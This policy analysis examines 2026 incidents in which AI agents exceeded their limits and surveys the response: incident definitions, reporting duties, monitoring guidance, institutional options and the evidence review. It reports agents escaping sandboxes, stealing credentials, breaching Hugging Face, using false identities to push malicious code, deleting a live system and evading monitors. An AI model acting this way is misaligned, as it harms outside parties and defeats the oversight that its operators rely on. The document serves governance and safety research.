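In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review notes that investigators found no harm from the actions and warns against treating the 8% as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had disabled some safeguards. The institute reported the episode on 4 August.

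The institute has two teams working on loss of control, so it almost certainly knew of the danger. Yet it gave its agents an open connection and a task that left them room to go too far. Even at an institution that specialises in this threat, naming it in a mandate had not been enough to ensure that an ordinary test was designed with it in mind. By 1 October the institute had described extra network isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs.

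Anthropic's cases took longer to emerge. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest of those evaluations began. TechRadar lists a delay of 72 days for a tip to the police in Philadelphia, 84 days for the June incident at Australia's Medicare portal, and about four months for Google's case.

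These delays can reflect slow detection, as when a company reports an old breach the day after discovering it, or slow disclosure, as when a company knows about a breach for three months and keeps quiet. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and one more day to disclose it. A law requiring companies to notify victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner.

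### Who had a duty to report

American laws on reporting cyber incidents mostly apply to the organisation that suffers the incident. Only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to report to the Department of War, and listed companies have four days to file a disclosure with the securities regulator, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

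In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will impose a wider reporting duty once CISA's final rule takes effect. Infrastructure companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe one has occurred. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending in November. Under the rule, the government could learn sooner that an agent had broken into a power company, but it would not necessarily learn that a developer's agents had been escaping for six weeks beforehand.

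The laws written for AI also have gaps. California's SB 53 applies to developers, but its threshold is so high that the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. Constantin reports that the EU's AI Act may not cover the model OpenAI chiefly blames, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market and OpenAI had used this one only internally. If Constantin is right, the regulator with the strongest powers could examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach, but might have no authority over the main model involved.

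### What governments did next

The US Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it cannot simply be a reaction to that disclosure. Consumer law is also an awkward fit for the breach, because a regulator could ask whether a company misled people about its safety measures, but Hugging Face was not harmed as OpenAI's customer.

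Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. One Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, and another bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI systems. Requiring suppliers to report is an improvement on waiting for victims to do so, but the Pentagon bill would not cover developers without a large defence contract.

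The White House has relied on persuasion and threats. Technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. The Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report runaway agents immediately, but no published standard defines which events count. The closest thing to one is the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October.

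### What counts as a control incident

A control incident, in which an agent breaches its limits without being instructed to, can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The agencies compare this new category with the definition of an incident in federal cybersecurity law, which covers an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or an organisation's security and acceptable-use policies. The definition doesn't require a human intruder, so an agent's breach of its own operator's security policy could already count as a cybersecurity incident. The new category also covers actions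 unrelated to hacking, such as an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

NIST had sorted incidents differently five months earlier, when Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories at a workshop in May. The first covers attacks that compromise an AI system, and the second covers harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. The second category therefore includes both a criminal seeking help with a bioweapon and a model that invents facts or cheats on its task. This table applies a plain reading of all three schemes to hypothetical events.

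| Invented event | Federal cybersecurity law | NIST's May categories | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test enters another company's server unprompted | Incident | Malfunction, if it causes harm | Control incident |
| An agent offers malicious code to a project unprompted, and the maintainer refuses it | Probably an incident | Neither, because no harm followed | Control incident |
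| An agent makes a payment nobody authorised | Incident if it breaks a law or a relevant policy | Malfunction, if it causes harm | Control incident |
| An attacker hides text in a web page that hijacks an agent | Incident | AI under attack | Not primarily a control incident |
| A customer tells an agent to break into a hospital | Incident | Misuse | Not a control incident |

The second row shows the main advance. The May scheme counted harm, so it would have missed the British agent whose code the maintainer turned down. The October definition depends on whether the agent stayed within its limits, which a company can check before anyone gets hurt.

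The idea had appeared before October. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, told the May workshop about a 2021 white paper that separated unintentional AI failures from intentional attacks and listed "unauthorized decisions" among the unintentional failures. In July 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency plans for AI systems that escape human oversight.

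At the end of April 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents that covered risks from the agents' behaviour, among others, and urged close monitoring (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). The guidance was meant for organisations adopting agents in infrastructure and defence. It did not primarily address developers' and evaluators' own tests, where the summer's best-known incidents began.

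### The ten practices

The October document has ten practices in five stages. Many are the ordinary security measures described earlier, such as limiting an agent's access and network connections. These details come from the agencies' text and from summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Practice | Among the things it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | A written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement |
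| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, and external auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent, and records of its reasoning as well as its actions |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the system that reads it |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeping model weights, intermediate versions and the actions that controls rejected |
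| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Rules for control failures, and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | A record of the decision and of the risk that remains |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent exploited, even if they were not the final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Legally required reports, then voluntary ones to CAISSI and the NSA |
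| Report | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Recovery from an incident during training includes a step with no counterpart in ordinary cybersecurity, because the model can learn from the response. The developer should avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident and avoid making later misbehaviour harder to detect. If engineers train a model to stop doing whatever their monitor flags, it may learn to do the same thing in a way the monitor misses.

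The agencies also warn against relying on AI systems alone to restrain other AI systems, but developers already come close to doing this. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much material for people to read. METR's own investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 583 hours to read them, or 73 eight-hour days, so people can check the most important facts but need automated tools to find them first.

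External auditors are also in short supply. Johnson reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. An investigation of this kind needs both those firms' greater expertise in tracing an intrusion and METR's greater knowledge of why an agent might have attempted it.

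### Would the guidance have stopped the breach?

Under the October definition, OpenAI already had a control incident on 26 May, because its agents had broken out of their isolation, although they had not yet harmed anyone outside. If OpenAI had followed the practices, it would have stopped the affected runs, paused similar agents and restarted only when senior leaders were satisfied with the risk. It would also have assumed in July that agents that had found one flaw would look for another. These steps would probably have prevented the attack.

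Companies may well not follow the guidance, because it is voluntary. OpenAI already knew that agents were supposed to stay inside their sandbox, and a company that lets a test continue after its own team has seen an escape might also ignore the ten recommended practices. The most useful practices remove discretion. If a company has decided beforehand that any contact with the internet stops the run, an employee who notices such contact does not need to persuade anyone to stop it. Requiring approval from senior leaders is weaker protection, since they also want the test finished.

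An article in National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That could give the guidance some of the force of a rule without a new law. But the same article advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations so that they can keep the results confidential. The threat of lawsuits may therefore make companies more careful to prevent incidents but less willing to share what they learn from them.

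### Responding before anyone knows the cause

The definition depends on whether anybody instructed the agent, and usually only the agent's operator can find that out. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it but could not see the agent's instructions. Even OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Other victims will have the same difficulty, because criminals also use agents. On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI tools to automate parts of their attacks on federal agencies and infrastructure (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). CISA said the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit. A victim looking at its own network may therefore be unable to tell a criminal's agent from a developer's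 runaway agent.

This doesn't seriously weaken the guidance as a containment plan, because in either case the victim should revoke credentials and save its logs, and the developer should stop the agent. The distinction matters later, when police want a suspect and researchers want to know why the agent departed from its task. But it also complicates reporting, because a company that has to pick a category on the first day may pick the wrong one, and its report may then never reach the people who could use it.

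CISA published a new reporting form for cyber incidents on 9 November. The form lists four kinds of incident (malware, deception, hacking and insider threats) and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to describe activity, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). None of the four options covers an agent acting without instructions, although CISA had helped to define the control incident 24 days before it published the form.

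The form would still work well for a victim like Hugging Face, which needs only to describe what it saw. Consistent descriptions could also help CISA notice that several victims had encountered the same developer's agents. The form works less well for the developer, whose closest option is probably "insider threat". The October guidance sends information about control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA instead, so the victim's report and the developer's may go to different agencies, and someone would have to match them. A simple first step would be to add a question about whether an AI agent was involved, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Organisations that sign in can already follow up with CISA after submitting a report, so they could correct their answer later.

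### Victims and near-misses

The TechRadar article argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. This is partly unfair, because under practice 8 developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent exploited and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. That would have covered the other organisations whose exposed credentials OpenAI's agents used on their way into Hugging Face. The criticism is stronger on timing. Legal deadlines apply only where a law already sets them, and victims cannot enforce a voluntary request to notify them.

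A strict reporting deadline would help most where a developer already knows about a breach. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because there was no breach to tell it about on 26 May. An outside body that learned of the May escape could have asked why the tests were still running, and other developers could have checked their own sandboxes. That would depend on developers reporting near-misses and incidents that stay within the company, which most laws do not require.

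The guidance invites such reports. The Eurasia Review piece argues that companies still lack a common format, so one may call an event a safety anomaly while another calls it a cyber incident. It proposes a short record of the agent's task, what the agent did beyond that task, how people detected and contained it, whom it affected, and the conditions under which the tests resumed. The record would separate the agent's actions from theories about its intentions. Companies could give regulators the technical details in confidence and publish a summary that would not help attackers.

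Incident reports would also be more useful if they included how many runs the company monitored. If one developer reports 50 incidents in 10,000 runs and another reports 50 in 100, their rates are 0.5% and 50%, but a list of incidents would make them look equally careful. The UK institute published the total as well as the number of bad runs, which makes its disclosure more useful than most. Even with totals, a developer with poor monitoring will report fewer incidents than one that monitors closely, so regulators should not treat a low number as proof of good control.

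The main objection to the proposal is cost, since small research teams may not have the staff to keep protected logs and write detailed reports. Collections based on news stories are cheaper. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that covers actual harm and hazards that could cause it. The OECD acknowledges that public reporting captures only part of what happens. For example, a sandbox escape that stays within the company will seldom make the news.

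It is unclear how many incidents go unreported. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent incident that led to exposed data, disruption or financial loss. This category is much broader than control incidents, since it could include an agent that followed a bad instruction, so the figure is little evidence of how often agents exceed their limits. It is still a reason to look for incidents outside developers' tests as well.

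### What existing cybersecurity practice supplied

Most of the successful response in 2026 was ordinary security work. Hugging Face detected an intrusion and revoked the credentials the attacker was using. OpenAI patched a flaw and traced the activity, though too late. None of this required a theory of AI, and a government with only its pre-2026 cybersecurity apparatus could still have given useful advice.

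The October guidance also borrows heavily from NIST, following the incident-response recommendations finalised the previous year (NIST, 2025) and tying its practices to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The agencies published the guidance three months after the attack on Hugging Face. They could hardly have worked so fast if they had also needed to invent logging, access control and recovery planning. The guidance grants no legal rights, so its speed cannot fairly be compared with the six years nuclear inspectors took to obtain a new protocol, which gave inspectors such rights.

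The old practice falls short in showing what an agent is doing and why. Participants in the May workshop said that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and identities may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted records of the agent's reasoning and a common format for reports. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, likewise considers frameworks such as NIST's inadequate for AI systems whose decisions nobody can observe or whose behaviour nobody can control. It adds that organisations unable to tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than they need to. This would seriously disrupt a hospital or a bank, although a developer running an internal test can usually stop everything without much harm.

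NIST is now trying to fill these gaps. Besides revising its incident-response guide, it plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users, according to its 2 November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST will also set up a standing group to run exercises and share lessons. The first exercise could begin with the situation on 26 May instead of 11 July, when an employee has just seen agents on the internet and has to find someone with the authority to stop the test.

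## Extending existing bodies or creating new ones

The October guidance on control incidents gave new work to existing agencies, including NIST's AI centre, CAISI. This was the quickest option, but governments can instead widen the mandate of their AI security institutes, put cybersecurity or intelligence agencies in charge, create a body that deals only with loss of control, or prepare for AI emergencies of any kind. They must also decide how much to spend on loss of control when people are already misusing AI.

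### Widening the mandate of AI security institutes

Institute staff already know how to test advanced models, and some can examine them before release. *Signals in the Noise*, a study by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that no other independent body has matched the British institute's access to companies' models. Adding loss of control to an institute's mandate is also easy. Britain's institute already works on it, and the American centre would need little more than a change to its mission statement.

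However, the access depends on companies' goodwill. After Iraq, governments dealt with a similar weakness by giving nuclear inspectors wider rights through the Additional Protocol instead of founding a second inspectorate. An AI institute would need an equivalent, such as a legal right to examine models that companies use only internally.

A wider mandate without more money could also weaken the work on misuse, much as FEMA lost staff and influence in a department focused on terrorism. CAISSI has $10 million a year and would probably have to move people away from biological and cyber risks to do much more on loss of control.

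### Giving the task to cybersecurity and intelligence agencies

An AI agent that breaks into a server looks to its victim much like any other intruder. Agencies that track intruders can handle sensitive reports securely and have long experience of finding people who hide. The NSA already has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October guidance. Rovner thinks spies should stick to what only secrets can reveal. On that view, intelligence agencies would have a smaller role, because the best evidence about a runaway agent is in its developer's logs, which a government can obtain by law.

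Bollinger and colleagues examined whether intelligence methods would work against AI systems. Over 12 weeks they interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety. They also adapted the Diamond Model, a standard tool that describes an intrusion by its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim. It was useful for describing capabilities and infrastructure, which analysts can observe without knowing what the attacker wants. Other assumptions that analysts make about human attackers applied poorly to AI systems.

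| What analysts assume about a human attacker | Why an AI agent may not fit | What analysts can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| His goals follow from ideology, money or politics | Nobody has established that current systems have goals as people do | The agent's actions, compared with its assigned task |
| He has to break in | An agent at work in an organisation already has access | Whether its permitted actions are in proportion to the task |
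| He works at a human pace | An agent could act within hours, or imitate office hours | Automated screening, with people judging what it flags |
| He has associates and buys stolen passwords or tools | One agent could carry out a whole attack alone | The agent's link to its developer, while that is still traceable |
| The main question is who did it | The behaviour could be a fault, a hijacking, normal operation or a publicity stunt | No established method |

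One investigator called the comparison of rogue agents with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Investigators can draw on decades of research into what even an unfamiliar Russian-backed group might want, but they have no such research on rogue agents. Bollinger and colleagues reply that this is less true of an agent inside an organisation, where investigators know its task, permissions and supervisors.

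The three interviewees who discussed how to tell an autonomous agent from a person using AI agreed that the best sign was what the agent produced. It might do far more than its task required, or use the skills of a state intelligence service for a trivial purpose. This is a sensible lead, but three opinions are weak evidence, and nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause. One of the three pointed out that security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little data to test the idea on.

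Bollinger and colleagues also object that national security bodies tend to watch foreign adversaries, while many of the risky systems are used at home. An agency that assigned its best analysts to Chinese models might pay little attention to an American developer's test environment.

### A dedicated monitoring network

*Signals in the Noise* bases its case for a new body on two threat models. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the second, "institutional compromise", a system with legitimate access gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The paper's example of the second is a defence ministry's logistics system that reroutes supplies for efficiency and gives its supervisors plausible explanations. After six months the ministry can't easily override the system, and troops at the front run short of supplies.

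Bollinger and colleagues would put institutional compromise first because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They cite an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

They argue that current governance was not designed for loss of control. Regulation by category of risk depends on officials foreseeing the harm, ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance, and rules that improve with experience depend on mistakes being reversible. The argument is too broad for the EU, whose code identifies loss of control as a risk and whose regulators can demand changes to a model. Their stronger point is that nobody continuously monitors AI systems in use, after a company has finished its tests and before a regulator hears of any harm.

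One proposal is an international network that would watch for early warning signs and share them, but would not regulate companies or manage emergencies. Governments, AI institutes, universities, charities and individual analysts would contribute, mostly from open sources such as procurement records, code repositories and developers' forums. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already tried one part of this. It reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first. Because people choose which conversations to share, the counts do not measure how common the behaviour is, and some of the rise may reflect heavier use.

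Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources miss much of the best evidence. On 23 June 2026, they wrote that they could not test their methods on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. OpenAI had seen its agents on the internet four weeks earlier, but the public did not know. The study had also identified monitoring after deployment as the main gap, whereas the summer's best-known escapes began in companies' own tests.

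One model for the network is the IAEA's system for collecting open-source information. But the IAEA also has inspectors who can visit a site when a report looks suspicious. The network would have no inspectors and would depend on AI institutes to help it get data from companies.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 million over the first two to three years. They want philanthropic foundations to provide most of it, since money from AI companies would compromise the network. But foundations answer only to themselves and can withdraw quickly, and those that fund AI safety are mostly American or British. The proposal would therefore limit the share that any one donor or region could give.

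### Preparedness for any kind of AI emergency

A government that cannot tell which danger will come first may do better to prepare for several. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommend that the US government build three capacities:

- **Situational awareness** means knowing what new AI systems can do and what risks they bring. The government would make CAISSI's predecessor, CAISI, its lead agency on AI risk, fund it properly and protect whistleblowers. It would also plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed.
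- **Policy agility** is the ability to change rules quickly. A group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate agencies, and officials would draft plans for particular scenarios beforehand.
- **Incident response** means containing the damage. Government, companies and nonprofits would hold regular exercises together and review what went wrong after each incident.

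One political argument for preparing for AI disasters is aimed at people who fear that safety work will slow the industry. The argument is that preparation protects innovation, because a disaster could set AI back by decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

Most of these measures work regardless of who or what causes the harm. Whistleblower protection might have helped an employee who saw escaped agents in May and could not get the tests stopped, and it would equally help one who saw a colleague selling model weights. But general preparedness measures still need specialists to recognise the danger, write the scenarios and understand the model. Egan and colleagues give much of that work to a centre that was still short of money a year later.

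NIST has begun to build some of this capacity. MeriTalk reports that more than 400 people took part in NIST's May workshop, and that the agency plans a task group of developers and evaluators on monitoring and containing agents.

Governments cannot rely on companies' own preparations, because managers can end them. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had crossed dangerous thresholds. The news came shortly after OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. The post's title overstates the problem, since several governments have made some preparations, but the episode is a good reason for them to have their own experts.

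### Comparing the options

| | AI security institutes | Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies | Dedicated monitoring network | General preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to developers | Good in Britain, but voluntary | Voluntary reports, and cyber reports where a law requires them | Open sources, plus whatever others share | Depends on the lead agency |
| Technical skill | Strong on testing models | Strong on intrusions, weaker on why a model acted | Has to recruit against companies' salaries | Strong on response, but needs specialists |
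| Legal power | None over developers in Britain or the US | Strong against criminals and foreign states, weak over internal tests | None | Only what lawmakers have already passed |
| Independence | Needs companies' goodwill | Independent of companies but not of ministers | Independent of both, but relies on donors | Depends on who leads |
| Secrecy | Can publish, if ministers allow it | Protects sensitive reports, but may keep lessons from the public | Mostly open, though published methods could help an agent evade detection | Can share most lessons from exercises |
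| Danger of neglecting misuse | Moderate, if the budget stays the same | Low, and they may neglect loss of control instead | Low, if the money is new | Low |

Extending the institutes looks like the best main option, provided lawmakers give them a right to examine models and fund the extra work with new money. Britain's institute has expertise but no powers, and a new body would start with neither. Cybersecurity agencies should keep handling intrusions and helping victims, as they do for other attacks. A small independent network would still be worth its cost as a check on the official bodies, because a government can silence its own institute, and CAISSI has already stopped publishing much of its research.

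The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Office already has the legal powers, so it would gain more from more staff and better tests than from a wider mandate.

### How good is the evidence?

Any of these options costs money that could go to better-documented risks. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so they were unlikely to dismiss the risk.

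Three raters independently judged each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to, such as deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" mark made a finding "speculative". Otherwise, a majority of "caution" marks made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result, and a majority of "reasonable" marks made it highly plausible or highly implausible.

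| Property | Studies for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting autonomously) | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fitted only the training conditions) | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
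| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing, for example, that it is being tested) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They stress that the phrase refers to the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study had high external validity. In many experiments on deception, for example, researchers had prompted the model heavily or given it a goal that rewarded deceit.

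The verdict may be too strong or too weak. The researchers favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking positive results, but the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several of the properties were becoming stronger. The scoring is also coarse. Goal misgeneralisation, with one doubtful study, gets the same verdict as deception, with seven assessments. The review covers only systems that seek power, so it leaves out cases where people gradually hand over decisions. Those cases are close to the institutional compromise that Bollinger and colleagues consider most urgent.

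### Proportionate spending and unequal standards of proof

Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources to give loss of control proportionate attention, without taking resources from risks that have stronger evidence. They also advise against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk. The two recommendations seem to conflict, because regulators would have to be guided by the strength of the evidence while also making allowances for weak evidence.

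The reason the evidence is weak explains how they fit together. Nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it copies itself across the internet, so researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, whether or not the danger is real. A lack of strong evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the risk of loss of control than to doubt a risk that researchers can test properly.

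Suppose a regulator initially sees a 30% chance that misuse is a real danger, and the same chance for loss of control. If misuse is a real danger, tests find strong evidence of it 80% of the time. Tests for loss of control are artificial, and if that danger is real, they find strong evidence of it 10% of the time. If a danger isn't real, its tests give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Regulator's belief (invented numbers) | Before the test | If the test finds nothing | If the test finds strong evidence |
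|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse danger | 30% | 8% | 87% |
| Loss of control | 30% | 29% | 46% |

A failed search for loss of control should barely reassure the regulator, unlike a failed search for misuse. The last column shows that a dramatic result from an artificial test should not change the regulator's mind much either. The sensible response is to fund better tests before large countermeasures, and Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in evaluation. Their argument could be misused, since anyone can protect a fear from disproof by saying that it is hard to test. Researchers can guard against this by stating beforehand which results would make them less worried.

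### What the incidents of 2026 add

The summer's incidents answer part of the objection about artificial settings. Agents acted against real companies and people without being asked to. The agent that used false identities deceived a software maintainer who was outside the experiment. The models were also newer than those that Uuk and colleagues assessed. On their scale, such cases would probably improve the external validity marks for agency and perhaps for deception.

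The incidents are much weaker evidence of power-seeking. An agent that steals credentials to complete a test has exceeded its limits, but its assigned task is enough to explain the theft. Developers had also switched off safeguards or left routes to the internet open, and they regained control afterwards. The cases show that further control incidents are very likely and can harm outsiders. They provide little evidence about whether an AI system could escape permanently.

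### Dividing money between misuse and loss of control

Sceptics can make a strong case without claiming that loss of control is impossible. Criminals already use AI, whereas the evidence for power-seeking comes mostly from staged experiments, and the review's most rigorous study found against situational awareness. Ordinary isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Spending on security therefore helps whatever one believes about AI systems' goals, while a separate budget for runaway superintelligence would take scarce specialists away from people who need protection now.

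People who think this work is underfunded reply that governments can learn from repeated frauds and cyberattacks but may not get a second chance after a permanent loss of control. Safeguards take years to develop, and published evidence is already a generation behind the newest models. The sums are also small next to industry spending. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, 6,400 times the start-up cost of the proposed monitoring network.

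Expert opinion does not settle the matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over five years. The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" an average 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. But that category includes harm from misuse, misaligned systems and accidents. The deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was a separate category, which also ranked among the five most severe. Either camp could therefore cite the study. Its percentages are also averages of personal belief rather than measured frequencies.

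The sceptics are right about priorities for most current spending, but their argument does not justify spending nothing on loss of control. The first few million pounds spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the same sum added to a large programme. Suppose the harm prevented grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money prevents twice the harm, and a given sum prevents three times as much harm when spent on misuse as when spent on loss of control. The best split then gives loss of control 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of the budget. If the same sum prevents equal harm in both areas, loss of control gets half. People who disagree sharply about the danger may therefore favour different shares but still agree that loss of control should get some funding.

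Much of the money need not be divided, because it pays for work that helps against both threats. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication are useful against misuse as well, and the same is true of secure test environments and protected logs. The two threats compete for money mainly when work serves only one purpose, such as checking customers' identities or studying how to contain a model that resists its operator. An institute that does both kinds of single-purpose work should publish what it spends on each, which Britain's does not, so that outsiders can see whether one is crowding out the other.
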